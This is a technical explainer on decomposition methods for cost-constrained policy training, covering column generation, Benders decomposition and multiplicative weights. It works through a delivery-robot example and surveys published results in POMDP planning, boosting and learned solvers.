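| Safe, Middle, Fast | half Safe, half Fast | 5 | 1.25 | 0 | nothing above 0 | 5 |

In the first round, any price between 0 and 1 is valid. Raising the limit above 4 would add no reward, because Middle is the best policy on the list, while lowering it would lose one point of reward per unit, because the robot would have to mix in some Safe. Fast has a positive value at every price in that range, so it enters the list. In the second round, Safe and Fast both have a value of 0 and Middle has a value of −1, so the method stops at a reward of 5.

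The pricing value also gives an upper bound. By linear programming duality, the master problem's optimal value equals $\lambda d + w$. Adding $v$ cancels $w$:

$$(\lambda d + w) + v = \lambda d + \max_\pi \bigl\{ J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,J_c(\pi) \bigr\} = D(\lambda).$$

The bound is therefore the dual function from Lagrangian relaxation. In the first round it is 10 at a price of 0 and 6 at a price of 1, and the price the developer gets depends on the solver. The simplex method returns one end of the range, and Lübbecke and Desrosiers describe its choice as essentially random. An interior-point solver might return 0.5, which gives a bound of 8. In larger problems, different prices can also lead to different columns, and the bound can get worse from one round to the next, so practitioners use stabilisation methods to reduce these swings.

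The robot's price reaches exactly 1.25 after two rounds because, as Lübbecke and Desrosiers explain, the master problem uses every solution so far, not only the latest one. The master problem also supplies the mixture directly. When there are very many constraints, it may be too large to solve, and subgradient steps may be the only practical choice, but a developer with a handful of safety limits has far too few constraints to face this problem.

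The master problem uses only each policy's expected reward and expected cost. The policy itself can be a table or a neural network because, as Lübbecke points out, the master problem stays linear even when the subproblem isn't. He also notes that column generation never became competitive for linear programs in general and owes its success to integer programming. *Branch-and-Price* (Desrosiers, Lübbecke and colleagues, 2024) calls its combination with branch and bound probably the standard approach to integer programs made of linked blocks, with hundreds of published applications. Constrained training needs only the linear program, where column generation has the weaker record. But the usual alternative, solving the whole linear program directly, isn't available for a camera-guided robot.

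### Planning with unreliable observations

In *The LP/POMDP Marriage*, Yost and Washburn (2000) used policies as columns to plan air strikes. Their planner divided aircraft, weapons and sensors among targets, and a sensor could report a destroyed target as intact or the reverse. The problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the decision-maker never sees the state itself, only signals that depend on it. Each policy covers one target and prescribes when to strike, look or wait, and how to react to each sensor report. With one type of strike and one type of sensor, there are 3 policies for one stage, 15 for two and about 4.3 billion for five.

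The test problem had nine stages, 65 types of target and 278 constraints. With exact pricing, the method came within 0.1 percent of its upper bound after 76 rounds and 2,028 seconds on a desktop computer. Solving the master problems took only 31 of those seconds. Yost and Washburn then used a faster, approximate algorithm for pricing and made it more accurate as the gap closed. This took 79 rounds but only 188 seconds. The approximate algorithm also produced an upper limit on the value it might have missed, so the overall bound remained valid.

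Most of the improvement came early. The gap was 5 percent after 38 seconds and 1 percent after 80, but closing the last 0.1 percent took another 464 seconds and raised the reward by only 0.006 percent. Column generation typically slows like this near the end, an effect known as tailing off.

The prices also explain why the optimal policies sometimes wait a stage or two before the first strike. Early strikes had a higher price than late ones because valuable targets may need several rounds of striking and looking, so they have to come first. For less valuable targets, it was better to wait until the price fell. An ordinary POMDP with one fixed price for all stages can't produce this behaviour.

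The resource limits held only on average. For planners who can never exceed their stock, Yost and Washburn used the solution as a guide. They made whole-number assignments for the current stage, simulated the outcome and solved the problem again for the remaining stages. Over 180 simulations, the mean result was within 5 percent of the optimum under average limits. No plan with strict limits can beat that optimum on average.

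*Column Generation Algorithms for Constrained POMDPs* (Walraven and Spaan, 2018) extends the approach and its theory. It considers several independent agents that share one limit on expected cost. The counting argument that limits randomisation to one state of a CMDP also applies here, so at most one agent has to randomise. The agents choose their policies before they start and don't need to communicate afterwards.

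Exact POMDP algorithms work only for tiny problems, and Walraven and Spaan examined what goes wrong when an approximate algorithm does the pricing. The price can stop changing before the mixture is optimal, so ending the search when the price settles may be too early. The usual bound may also be too low, because the solver may have missed the best policy. Even the expected reward and cost of the policy it did find can be hard to compute.

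Their algorithm, CGCP, addresses each problem. It converts every policy into a policy graph, a flowchart with an action at each node and an arrow for each possible observation. A simple recursion then gives the policy's exact reward and cost, so the column is correct even if a better one exists. To compute the bound, CGCP uses an upper bound from the POMDP solver instead of the value of the policy found. When the price stops changing, CGCP gives the solver more time per call instead of stopping.

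Walraven and Spaan compared CGCP with CALP, the strongest earlier algorithm, on robot navigation tasks. The robot earned 1,000 for reaching a goal, and its expected number of moves was limited. The gap in the table is the difference between the reward and the algorithm's own upper bound when the limit is 4 moves.

| Task | CGCP reward | CGCP gap | CALP reward | CALP gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 950.00 | 0.00 | 950.00 | 0.00 |
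| 4x3 | 815.56 | 0.14 | 811.17 | 4.53 |
| Maze20 | 182.49 | 14.48 | 62.01 | 199.29 |
| Hallway | 240.16 | 102.25 | 88.71 | 313.80 |

On Hallway, CGCP earned almost three times as much as CALP, but CGCP's bound shows that a better policy might earn up to 43 percent more than CGCP did. A developer couldn't learn this from the comparison with CALP alone.

Walraven and Spaan also tested CGCP on maintaining two to six bridges with a shared budget. Its solutions to all 20 of these problems came within about half a percent of the bound. With six bridges, cutting the budget from 80 to 20 percent of what an unconstrained plan would spend lowered the reward by only 11 percent. As in the military problem, the limits applied to averages. In one online advertising problem with a limit of 8.17 on expected cost, the standard deviation of the actual cost was 5.34.

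### Games and boosting

Constrained training can also be viewed as a game in which one player picks a policy to maximise the Lagrangian and the other picks a price to minimise it. In column generation, there are too many policies to list, but the master problem can optimise over every price. In some games, both players have too many options to consider in full.

In *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003), McMahan, Gordon and Blum studied a game in which a robot plans a path while an adversary places sensors that make some paths worse for the robot. Their double oracle algorithm keeps a short list of options for each player and solves the game restricted to those lists. It then computes each player's best response to the other's current mixture of options, adds any response that improves that player's result, and stops when neither player can improve.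 They found the algorithm at least ten times faster on this problem than solving the full linear program.

Suppose the robot can take a left or a right corridor, and the adversary can put a camera in one of them. Being seen costs 1, and a long detour that avoids both corridors costs 0.8. Each player's list starts with only "left". The robot's best response to a camera on the left is to go right, and the adversary's best response to that is to move the camera to the right. Once both lists contain both corridors, each player picks one with equal probability, and the expected cost is 0.5. The detour would cost more, so it never enters the robot's list.

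Lanctot and colleagues introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO) in 2017. PSRO uses reinforcement learning to compute the best responses, so the lists can contain neural policies. The method often works with short lists, but in the worst case the number of policies it must add grows exponentially with the size of the game.

Boosting, a technique for combining many weak classifiers into one strong classifier, can also use column generation. In LPBoost, which Demiriz, Bennett and Shawe-Taylor published in 2002, each classifier $h_i$ votes +1 or −1 on every training example $z_j$, whose correct label is $y_j$. The master problem chooses the voting weights $x_i$:

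$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{x,\,\delta \ge 0,\;\rho}\quad & \rho - \nu \sum_j \delta_j \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_i x_i\,y_j\,h_i(z_j) + \delta_j \ge \rho \quad \text{for every example } j, \qquad \sum_i x_i = 1 .
\end{aligned}
$$

Here ρ is the margin by which the weighted vote should be right on each example, $\delta_j$ is the shortfall on example $j$, and ν is the penalty per unit of shortfall. Each example has a dual price, which is positive only if the current vote's margin on that example does not exceed ρ. Pricing means training a new classifier on the examples weighted by these prices. An existing learning algorithm can do this and needs no information about the master problem, just as a reinforcement learning algorithm can train on a penalised reward. Later work used the same scheme to build fair rule sets.

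### Neural networks as columns

*CG4AI* (Magnouche, Driouch and colleagues, 2026) extends LPBoost to neural networks with limits on their outputs. Its master problem chooses weights for the networks that minimise total training loss, subject to linear constraints on their combined output for a list of inputs. Each constraint has a dual price, and the pricing step trains a new network with a loss function that rewards it for helping to satisfy constraints with high dual prices. The final system averages the networks' outputs using the master problem's weights, so the constraints hold for every input on the list once the master problem satisfies them.

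In the main application, the neural networks decide how to split traffic among the paths of a telecommunications network without overloading any link. This is a neural policy for a single-step task. Since there are infinitely many possible traffic demands, CG4AI also searches for demands that would overload a link and adds them to the list as new constraints. It adds both columns and rows, much as the double oracle algorithm extends both players' lists. For one link in a Polish network, the overload started at 25 percent and shrank as the method added neural networks and constraints.

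Magnouche and colleagues tested 41 configurations and obtained solutions without overloads for most of them. Three reached the 999-iteration limit without converging, and the longest run took about 45 hours. The scheme suits this task because traffic can be split, so an average of several networks' outputs is also a routing. A robot that acts over many steps would need a mixture policy instead, as the two-door example showed.

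They also trained networks with only four hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits. With 1,000 training images, one variant of CG4AI satisfied all its constraints and reached 86.05 percent accuracy, compared with 70.98 percent for a single network trained without constraints, 52.00 percent for the penalty method and 61.35 percent for an augmented Lagrangian method. The comparison is biased in CG4AI's favour. CG4AI could combine up to 400 networks, and the test didn't include an ordinary ensemble of similar size, so part of the gain may come from averaging. The two penalty-based methods also satisfied only 11.2 and 16.7 percent of the constraints, while the unconstrained network satisfied 99.7 percent, which suggests that the penalty-based methods were poorly tuned.

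### When the oracle misses a policy

Until the last round, column generation can add any policy with a positive pricing value, even if it isn't the best one, so a quick, approximate search is enough. In the last round, the oracle has to prove that no such policy exists, because the optimality proof depends entirely on that result.

As in Lagrangian relaxation, missing a policy leads to a false bound, and here it also ends the search. If the robot's master problem contains Safe and Middle and the reinforcement learning run misses Fast, the best policy it finds is Middle, with a pricing value of 0. The method then stops and wrongly returns Middle as optimal, with 4 as both the reward and the upper bound. The error reduces the reward but doesn't make the robot less safe, because the mixture is still within its limit.

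An oracle known to come within ε of the best value would be good enough, because one can add ε to the bound. The solvers in the two POMDP studies provided such guarantees, but reinforcement learning with neural networks normally doesn't. Magnouche and colleagues acknowledge that CG4AI has no optimality certificate when it trains networks by local search. For networks with a single hidden layer, they suggest exact pricing by mixed-integer programming, which doesn't scale to large networks. They also suggest bounding the gap by the best value found over several restarts, but that isn't a valid bound, since every restart could miss the best network.

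Operations researchers who use learned oracles face the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning for Solving the Pricing Problem in Column Generation* (2025) trains an agent to build vehicle routes one stop at a time and stops when the agent can't produce an improving route. The agent's failure doesn't prove that no such route exists, but an exact algorithm could check the last round. *Beyond Decoupled Decisions* (2026) gives learning a smaller role in pricing. One learned policy chooses the order in which a search extends partial routes, and a second selects which of the resulting columns to pass to the master problem. The order of an exhaustive search affects its speed but not its answer, so learning the order can leave the bound intact.

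No exact algorithm exists for a camera-guided robot, but a developer can repeat the search at several prices that are optimal for the current master problem. Fast beats Middle by only 2 points at a price of 1 but by 6 at a price of 0, so a learner that misses Fast at one price may find it at the other. If every search fails, the evidence for Middle is stronger but still not proof.

Errors in measuring a policy's cost are more dangerous than missed policies because they can push the true expected cost over the limit. If test runs put Fast's cost at 7 instead of the true 8, the master problem will choose it with probability 4/7, which appears to use exactly the 4 units allowed. The true expected cost is about 4.57, 14 percent over the limit. Walraven and Spaan avoided this error by computing each policy's cost exactly from a known model. A developer without such a model has to estimate the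 cost from a finite number of runs, and can allow for error by entering a figure higher than the estimate for each policy in the master problem.

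## How does Benders decomposition work, and where has it reached policy learning?

Benders decomposition coordinates the parts of a problem by giving each a fixed amount of a shared resource and then adjusting the amounts, whereas Lagrangian relaxation and column generation penalize each part's use of the resource. Benders decomposition could be useful in AI training when several policies share one safety budget.

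Jacques Benders developed the method at Shell's laboratory in Amsterdam, where he had encountered linear programming through refinery planning, according to *Jacques Benders and his decomposition algorithm* (Aardal, Hurkens and Lenstra, 2025). He published it in *Partitioning procedures for solving mixed-variables programming problems* (1962). He considered problems with two groups of variables, in which fixing the first group, often yes-or-no decisions, leaves an ordinary linear program in the second. The master problem proposes values for the first group, and the subproblem's cut shows how the result could change with other values.

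### Dividing a budget between two robots

Suppose the delivery robot has to share its cost limit of 4 with a second robot, which counts stock. By mixing Safe and Fast, the delivery robot earns 1.25 points of reward per unit of expected cost, up to 8 units. The stock robot earns 2 points per unit up to 3 units, and nothing beyond that. The best split is therefore 1 unit for delivery and 3 for stock, which earns 1.25 + 6 = 7.25 points. A developer who doesn't know these rates in advance has to find the split from training runs.

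Let $V_i(b)$ be the highest reward that robot $i$ can earn with an expected cost of at most $b$. For any price λ ≥ 0, weak duality gives

$$V_i(b) \;\le\; \lambda b + \max_\pi \bigl\{ J_r(\pi) - \lambda J_c(\pi) \bigr\}.$$

The maximum doesn't depend on $b$, so the right-hand side is a straight line that never falls below the reward curve. This line is an optimality cut. If λ is the correct multiplier for the current allotment, the line touches the curve there. Solving one subproblem therefore gives an upper bound on the robot's reward at every other allotment.

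The master problem uses a variable $\theta_i$ for each robot's estimated reward:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{b \ge 0,\;\theta}\quad & \theta_1 + \theta_2 \\
\text{subject to}\quad & b_1 + b_2 \le 4, \qquad \theta_i \le \text{every cut found so far for robot } i .
\end{aligned}
$$

The master problem's optimal value is an upper bound on the best total reward, because the cuts never underestimate the reward an allotment can earn. The reward the robots earn with an allotment is a lower bound. When the two bounds are equal, the allotment is optimal.

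| Allotment (delivery, stock) | Reward earned | Prices | New cuts | Next allotment | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 5 + 0 = 5 | 1.25 and 2 | θ₁ ≤ 1.25b₁, θ₂ ≤ 2b₂ | (0, 4) | 8 |
| (0, 4) | 0 + 6 = 6 | 1.25 and 0 | θ₂ ≤ 6 | (1, 3) | 7.25 |
| (1, 3) | 1.25 + 6 = 7.25 | – | none needed | – | 7.25 |

After the first round, the cuts do not yet reflect that the stock robot can run out of useful work, so the master problem gives it the whole budget. The second round shows that the fourth unit adds no value, and the third confirms the optimum.

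The method often jumps from one extreme to the other. *The Benders Decomposition Algorithm* (Rahmaniani, Crainic and colleagues, 2016) lists this zigzagging among the method's main drawbacks, along with ineffective early rounds and slow convergence near the end. One remedy is to add a separate cut for each part of the problem, as in the example, instead of a single cut for the total. *A multicut algorithm for two-stage stochastic linear programs*, by Birge and Louveaux, gives theoretical and experimental reasons to expect fewer rounds this way.

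The bounds meet in the example because the robots may mix policies. If the delivery robot had to commit to one policy, its duality gap would keep the bounds from meeting. Rahmaniani and colleagues point out that the classical method can't handle subproblems that require integer solutions. In 1972 Geoffrion extended the method to nonlinear convex subproblems, whose multipliers come from convex duality.

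### When an allotment is impossible

Suppose the stock robot can't operate with an expected cost below 1. The subproblem then has no solution under the first allotment, (4, 0), and must return a feasibility cut that rules out that allotment.

*L-Shaped Linear Programs with Applications to Optimal Control and Stochastic Programming* (Van Slyke and Wets, 1969) computes such cuts by letting the subproblem break its constraints and minimising the total violation. For the stock robot, the smallest violation is $1 - b_2$ when the allotment $b_2$ is below 1. The dual prices of this problem give the cut $1 - b_2 \le 0$, so the master problem must allot at least 1 unit from then on. The method ends after finitely many rounds because each cut comes from a corner or an unbounded direction of the dual problem, there are finitely many of these, and no cut appears twice.

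Van Slyke and Wets had in mind control problems in which a system has to stay within limits at every time step, such as a vehicle that must stay inside a corridor. Writing out all the limits can make the linear program enormous, although most of them hold automatically at most times. Their algorithm first ignores the limits on the system's state, solves for the best controls and checks where the system would go. If the system would break some limits, the algorithm adds the broken limits together into one inequality and uses the system's linear dynamics to rewrite it in terms of the controls. The algorithm produces a fixed sequence of controls, which can't react to surprises as a policy can.

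The L-shaped method applies Benders decomposition to decisions that people must make before they know some random outcome, such as demand, and can partly correct afterwards. Each possible outcome has its own correction problem, and the first decision links these problems. The method became a standard tool for planning under uncertainty.

### Column generation on the dual

Benders decomposition is column generation applied to the dual problem, as Van Slyke and Wets showed for linear programs. The delivery robot's master problem from column generation makes this visible. Its dual, with a limit of $d$, is

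$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0,\; w} \;\lambda d + w \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \ge J_r(\pi_i) - \lambda J_c(\pi_i) \;\text{ for every policy } \pi_i \text{ found so far.}$$

This is a Benders master problem whose decision variable is the price λ. The variable $w$ estimates the best reward any policy can earn after that price is deducted, and each policy contributes one cut. With Safe and Middle, the cuts are $w \ge 0$ and $w \ge 4 - 4\lambda$, and the minimum of $4\lambda + w$ is 4. Fast adds the cut $w \ge 10 - 8\lambda$, which raises the minimum to 5 at a price of 1.25. Column generation produced the same numbers.

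A weak oracle still affects the two methods differently. In column generation, a training run that misses a policy leaves the dual problem without a cut, which a later run can supply. In the two-robot problem, missing a policy adds an incorrect cut to the master problem, and further cuts can't correct the error because they can only lower the estimates.

### A false cut

Suppose the stock robot's training run goes badly in the second round. With an allotment of 4 units, it finds a policy that earns 4 instead of 6, and again returns a price of 0. The new cut is θ₂ ≤ 4, which says that the stock robot can't earn more than 4, whatever its allotment.

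In the master problem, more than 2 units of stock counting now adds no reward, so it proposes (2, 2), with an upper bound of 2.5 + 4 = 6.5. Even if training works perfectly in this round, the robots earn only 6.5. The bounds agree, so the method certifies (2, 2) as optimal, although (1, 3) earns 7.25. A single bad run in an earlier round caused this error. As with inexact pricing, the error reduces the reward but doesn't break the limit.

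A false feasibility cut has a similar effect. If a developer estimates the stock robot's minimum cost from a training run that fails to find the safest policy, the cut can exclude allotments that would have worked.

Approximate solutions can avoid this problem. Guigues (2018), in *Inexact Cuts in Stochastic Dual Dynamic Programming*, proves for linear programs that an approximate solution of the subproblem's dual still gives a valid cut if it satisfies all the dual constraints. If the solution's value is within ε of the optimum, the cut is off by at most ε at the current allotment.

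For the stock robot, the dual has a variable λ for the allotment and a variable μ for the cap of 3 useful units. Their sum must be at least 2, the reward per unit, and the resulting cut is θ₂ ≤ λb₂ + 3μ. The false cut θ₂ ≤ 4 corresponds to λ = 0 and μ = 4/3, which add up to less than 2. The values λ = 0 and μ = 2.2 meet the condition and give the cut θ₂ ≤ 6.6. This cut is too loose by 0.6, so the master problem's solution is (0.7, 3.3), with an upper bound of 7.475. The robots earn only 6.875 there, so the developer continues because a gap remains. An exact solution in the next round leads to (1, 3).

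A reinforcement learning run can't guarantee that a cut is valid, but a developer can test every trained policy against every cut. A stock policy with a cost of 3 and a reward of 6 would show that θ₂ ≤ 4 is false. After the false cut, however, the master problem never allots the stock robot more than 2 units, so to find the error the developer would have to try larger allotments or repeat the suspicious run.

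### Policies computed from cuts

Planners have long used cuts to compute policies when they have a model of the problem. Stochastic dual dynamic programming (SDDP) does this for decisions made in several stages with random events in between, such as adjusting an investment portfolio every month. At each stage, a set of cuts estimates the expected future cost of every possible state. A forward pass simulates decisions using the current cuts. A backward pass then starts from the last stage, solves the subproblems at the states the forward pass visited, and adds a cut to the stage before each one. The finished cuts define a policy that picks, in every state, the decision with the lowest sum of immediate and estimated future cost. The cuts serve the same purpose as a critic in reinforcement learning, except that each cut is a proven bound.

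Early cuts in SDDP are often poor and soon become irrelevant, so Guigues solves the first subproblems roughly and later ones more precisely. This reduced computing time by 6.2 to 11.1 percent on four portfolio problems. Guigues proves that the method converges to the optimum if the errors shrink to zero. *Inexact Cuts in Stochastic Dual Dynamic Programming Applied to Multistage Stochastic Nondifferentiable Problems* (Guigues, Monteiro and Svaiter, 2023) extended the approach to convex problems whose functions have kinks. The theory depends on convexity, but training a neural network is not a convex problem in its weights.

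Like Benders decomposition, constraint generation starts with a few constraints and adds those that the current solution breaks, but the constraints needn't come from a dual problem. Abbeel and Ng used it in 2004 for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. They described behaviour by a list of measurable features, such as how often a driver changes lanes. The master problem is to find reward weights for these features under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest possible margin. Reinforcement learning then finds a good policy for those weights, and a new constraint requires the expert to outperform that policy too. When the widest margin is close to zero, some mixture of the policies matches the expert's features almost exactly.

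A weak oracle does much less harm in this scheme than in the budget example. A mediocre policy still yields a true constraint, because the expert's margin over it depends only on two known behaviours. The margin may not shrink if training never finds good policies, but a small margin always means that a good mixture exists, provided the developer has measured the features accurately.

Gimelfarb, Taitler and Sanner (2025), in *Bounded-Error Policy Optimization for Mixed Discrete-Continuous MDPs*, use constraint generation to find a policy with a guaranteed maximum error. One of their examples is the control of water reservoirs. The outer problem chooses the parameters of a simple policy, for instance a rule that releases water above a certain level. The inner problem searches for the starting state and sequence of actions that beat this policy by the largest amount:

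$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; V(\alpha, s_1) - V(w, s_1),$$

where $w$ stands for the policy's parameters, $s_1$ for the starting state and α for the better sequence of actions. The outer problem adds this scenario as a constraint and chooses new parameters that minimise the largest error ε over all scenarios collected so far. If the method stops, the policy is the best in its class. If the developer interrupts it, the inner problem still gives a bound on the error, along with the scenario in which the policy does worst.

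For random events such as rainfall, the method covers only a range that contains each event with probability $p$. The guarantee then holds with probability $p^T$ over $T$ steps, so 95 percent confidence over ten steps requires a $p$ of about 99.5 percent. The comparison is also strict, because the inner problem optimizes actions with the random events already given.

The guarantee requires a solver that can bound the inner problem's true maximum, so Gimelfarb and colleagues use compact policies and explicit models. They note that common methods for learning neural policies provide no such error bound.

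### Reinforcement learning as an aid to Benders decomposition

Most recent work combining the two fields uses reinforcement learning to speed up Benders decomposition. In *Learning to Cut* (2026), Cai and Yu decide where to build charging stations for electric cars before demand is known. Each of their 100 demand scenarios yields a cut in every round, and adding every cut soon makes the master problem slow. They therefore train a small neural network to score the cuts, using information such as how badly the current solution violates each one, and add only ten per round. In training, they reward the network for closing the gap between the bounds and penalise it for time spent on the master problem.

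The network was trained on a problem with 8 possible stations and 12 customer sites, then tested on new demand data and larger problems. The table gives averages over five test sets. Each run stopped when the gap fell below 1 percent or after one hour.

| Stations × customer sites | Cuts added | Total time | Time on master problem | Rounds | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 12 | all 100 | 237.63 s | 222.03 s | 90.2 | 0.55% |
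| 8 × 12 | 10 selected | 44.43 s | 25.62 s | 106.6 | 0.95% |
| 10 × 15 | all 100 | 446.70 s | 418.17 s | 121.4 | 0.69% |
| 10 × 15 | 10 selected | 97.37 s | 60.25 s | 154.4 | 0.86% |
| 20 × 30 | all 100 | 3,600 s | 3,600 s | 185.0 | 38.89% |
| 20 × 30 | 10 selected | 3,600 s | 3,600 s | 325.2 | 28.39% |

Selecting cuts increased the number of rounds but made each round much faster. On the largest problem, neither version came close to finishing. Cai and Yu also compared their network with an earlier learned classifier, which saved almost no time. They did not compare it with a simple rule, such as adding the ten most violated cuts, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from learning and how much from adding fewer cuts.

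If the network selects cuts badly, it slows the solution but can't produce a false optimum. An exact solver computes every cut, and in a minimisation problem like this one, leaving out a valid cut only loosens the lower bound.

Other recent systems have similar safeguards. *Learning to control inexact Benders decomposition via reinforcement learning* (Li, Agyeman and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent to choose how precisely to solve the master problem in each round, which cut solution time by up to 27 percent on average. Stopping early can make the bound wrong, but the solver reports how far the master value might be from optimal, and the bound can be corrected by that amount. In a minimisation problem, a master value of 100 with a possible error of 5 percent becomes a valid lower bound of 95.

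*Graph-Based Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Benders Decomposition* (Agyeman, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network to propose solutions to the master problem and calls an exact solver when a proposal fails its checks. The method reduced solution time by 42 percent on a small test problem and by 23 percent on irrigation scheduling. *A Hybrid Reinforcement and Self-Supervised Learning Aided Benders Decomposition Algorithm* (2026) also falls back on an exact solver when the agent's proposal violates the master problem's own constraints.

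### Why neural training rarely uses it

Two searches of the preprint server arXiv for Benders decomposition in policy training turned up these four papers, only one of which uses cuts to compute a policy. *Fast and Continual Learning for Hybrid Control Policies using Generalized Benders Decomposition* (2024) deals with controllers that combine continuous actions with yes-or-no choices. The master problem makes the yes-or-no choices, and the subproblem returns feasibility and optimality cuts. The controls come from solving these optimisation problems, so the cuts don't train a neural network. The searches suggest that Benders decomposition has hardly reached neural policy training, though they may have missed work that uses other names for the method.

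False cuts are one likely reason. Another is that fixing an allotment doesn't make the subproblem much easier. The stock robot allotted 3 units still has a cost limit, so its developer needs a constrained training method in every round. Using a price instead removes the limit and leaves ordinary reinforcement learning. A third reason is that a problem with only one policy has no shared limit to divide.

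When separate teams train policies under a shared limit, allotments keep the combined policies within the limit in every round, as long as each team stays within its allotment. Price-based methods may exceed the limit until the price settles. But a single price can also solve the two-robot problem. At 1.25 per unit, the stock robot uses 3 units, and Safe and Fast give the delivery robot the same reward after subtracting the price of the units used. If the delivery robot runs Fast one time in eight, it uses the remaining unit and the total reward reaches 7.25.

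## How do multiplicative weights enforce constraints?

Like Lagrangian relaxation, the multiplicative weights method gives each constraint a weight, but it updates the weights by multiplying instead of adding. In each round, an oracle solves the problem with the constraints combined according to their weights. The algorithm then increases the weights of the constraints that the oracle's answer violates and reduces the weights of those it meets with room to spare. The output is the average of all the answers, which for policies means a mixture policy.

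*The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (Arora, Hazan and Kale, 2012) describes how researchers in several fields discovered the method independently. Game theorists studied a closely related method in the early 1950s. In machine learning, the boosting algorithm AdaBoost uses the method to put more weight on training examples that the latest classifier got wrong. Plotkin, Shmoys and Tardos applied it to large linear programs in *Fast Approximation Algorithms for Fractional Packing and Covering Problems* (1995). They classed their algorithm as Lagrangian relaxation and added a bound on its running time. Their applications included Held and Karp's bound for the travelling salesman problem and the cutting-stock problem.

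If $v_i^t$ is the amount by which the answer in round $t$ exceeds limit $i$, the new weights are

$$w_i^{t+1} = \frac{w_i^t \, e^{\eta v_i^t}}{\sum_j w_j^t \, e^{\eta v_j^t}},$$

where η is the step size and the division makes the weights add up to 1. To turn weights into prices, one chooses a highest total price $B$ and sets $\lambda_i = B w_i$. Since the prices would then always add up to $B$, one also includes a dummy constraint with a violation of zero, which takes up the weight that the real constraints don't need.

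### Five rounds with the delivery robot

The delivery robot has one cost limit of 4, so there are two weights, $w$ for the limit and $1-w$ for the dummy. With $B = 2$, the price is $\lambda = 2w$. The odds $w/(1-w)$ start at 1, and with a step size of 0.1, each round multiplies them by exp(0.1 × violation). Fast exceeds the limit by 4, so a round with Fast multiplies the odds by about 1.49. Safe is 4 below the limit, so a round with Safe divides them by the same number.

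| Round | w | λ | Oracle's answer | Violation | Average cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1 | Fast | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.599 | 1.197 | Fast | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.690 | 1.380 | Safe | −4 | 5.33 |
| 4 | 0.599 | 1.197 | Fast | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.690 | 1.380 | Safe | −4 | 4.8 |

From here on, the price alternates between 1.197 and 1.380, and the oracle's answer alternates between Fast and Safe. After 101 rounds, the oracle has returned Fast 51 times and Safe 50 times, so the average cost is 4.04 and the average reward is 5.05. The mixture approaches an equal mix of Fast and Safe, although the policy in the final round is always one or the other.

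### Regret

The guarantee for this procedure comes from the game in which one player chooses a policy and the other chooses a price. In each round, the price player collects the price times the violation. Over the five rounds, the player collects 4 × (1 + 1.197 − 1.380 + 1.197 − 1.380), or about 2.54. The violations add up to 4, so the player would have collected 8 with a fixed price of 2. Regret is the total from the best fixed choice minus the player's actual total, here 5.46, or 1.09 per round.

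Arora and colleagues prove that regret grows slowly whatever the sequence of violations. Their proof uses a slightly simpler update, which multiplies each weight by $1 + \eta x_i^t$, where $x_i^t$ is the violation scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The exponential update has almost the same bound. All $m$ weights start at 1, so the total starts at $m$. If $p_j^t$ is constraint $j$'s share of the total, round $t$ multiplies the total by $1 + \eta \sum_j p_j^t x_j^t$, which is at most $\exp(\eta \sum_j p_j^t x_j^t)$. No single weight can exceed the total, so for every constraint $i$,

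$$\prod_t \bigl(1 + \eta x_i^t\bigr) \;\le\; m \, \exp\Bigl(\eta \sum_t \sum_j p_j^t x_j^t\Bigr).$$

Taking logarithms, using $\ln(1+z) \ge z - z^2$ for $|z| \le 1/2$, and dividing by η gives

$$\sum_t x_i^t \;-\; \sum_t \sum_j p_j^t x_j^t \;\le\; \eta T + \frac{\ln m}{\eta}.$$

The left side is the regret for not having put all the weight on constraint $i$ from the start. If η is $\sqrt{\ln m / T}$ and $T$ is large enough to keep η below 1/2, the regret per round is at most $2\sqrt{\ln m / T}$, which shrinks to zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows. With a fixed step size η, the regret per round does not shrink to zero. In the robot example, it falls to 0.40 after 101 rounds but never below about 0.37.

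### From low regret to a good mixture

Let δ be the regret per round, $P^*$ the highest reward of any mixture within the limit, and $\bar\pi$ the mixture of all the oracle's answers. By weak duality, the Lagrangian in every round is at least $P^*$, because the oracle maximises it. Its average over the rounds is therefore also at least $P^*$. By the definition of regret, no fixed price could have lowered this average by more than δ, so

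$$J_r(\bar\pi) - \lambda \bigl(J_c(\bar\pi) - d\bigr) \;\ge\; P^* - \delta \qquad \text{for every } \lambda \text{ between } 0 \text{ and } B.$$

At λ = 0, this means that the mixture's reward is at most δ below the best possible. For the cost, one sets λ = B and uses the fact that at the correct price $\lambda^*$ no mixture has a Lagrangian above $P^*$. Combining the two inequalities gives

$$J_c(\bar\pi) - d \;\le\; \frac{\delta}{B - \lambda^*}.$$

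For the robot, $B - \lambda^*$ is 2 − 1.25 = 0.75. After five rounds the formula allows a violation of up to 1.46, and the actual violation is 0.8. If the developer had set $B$ to 1, the price could never have reached 1.25, so the oracle would have returned Fast in every round and the average cost would have stayed at 8.

The average price also gives an upper bound on $P^*$, because the dual function there is at most δ above $P^*$. After five rounds the average price is 1.231, which proves that no mixture within the limit can earn more than 5.08. The mixture and the average price together form an approximate saddle point, where neither player could gain more than 2δ by changing only its own choice. Freund and Schapire used this kind of averaging in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (1996) to prove von Neumann's minmax theorem, which states that in a zero-sum game with randomised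 choices it makes no difference who moves first. They developed the analysis further in *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999).

If the oracle's answers fall short of the true maximum, the reward guarantee weakens only by the average shortfall. For example, if one run in a hundred misses by 2 points, the guarantee weakens by 0.02 points, whereas in Benders decomposition a single bad run can leave a false cut in the master problem permanently. With multiplicative weights, however, an oracle that misses Fast in every round can still leave the robot with Middle forever, as in column generation.

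### Width and the number of rounds

Plotkin, Shmoys and Tardos studied problems with no objective, only $m$ constraints to satisfy at once. A developer can put the robot's problem in this form by requiring a reward of at least 5 and a cost of at most 4, and can then raise or lower the reward target to find the highest achievable one. The oracle's task is easier in this form because it only has to find a policy whose average violation under the current weights is at most zero.

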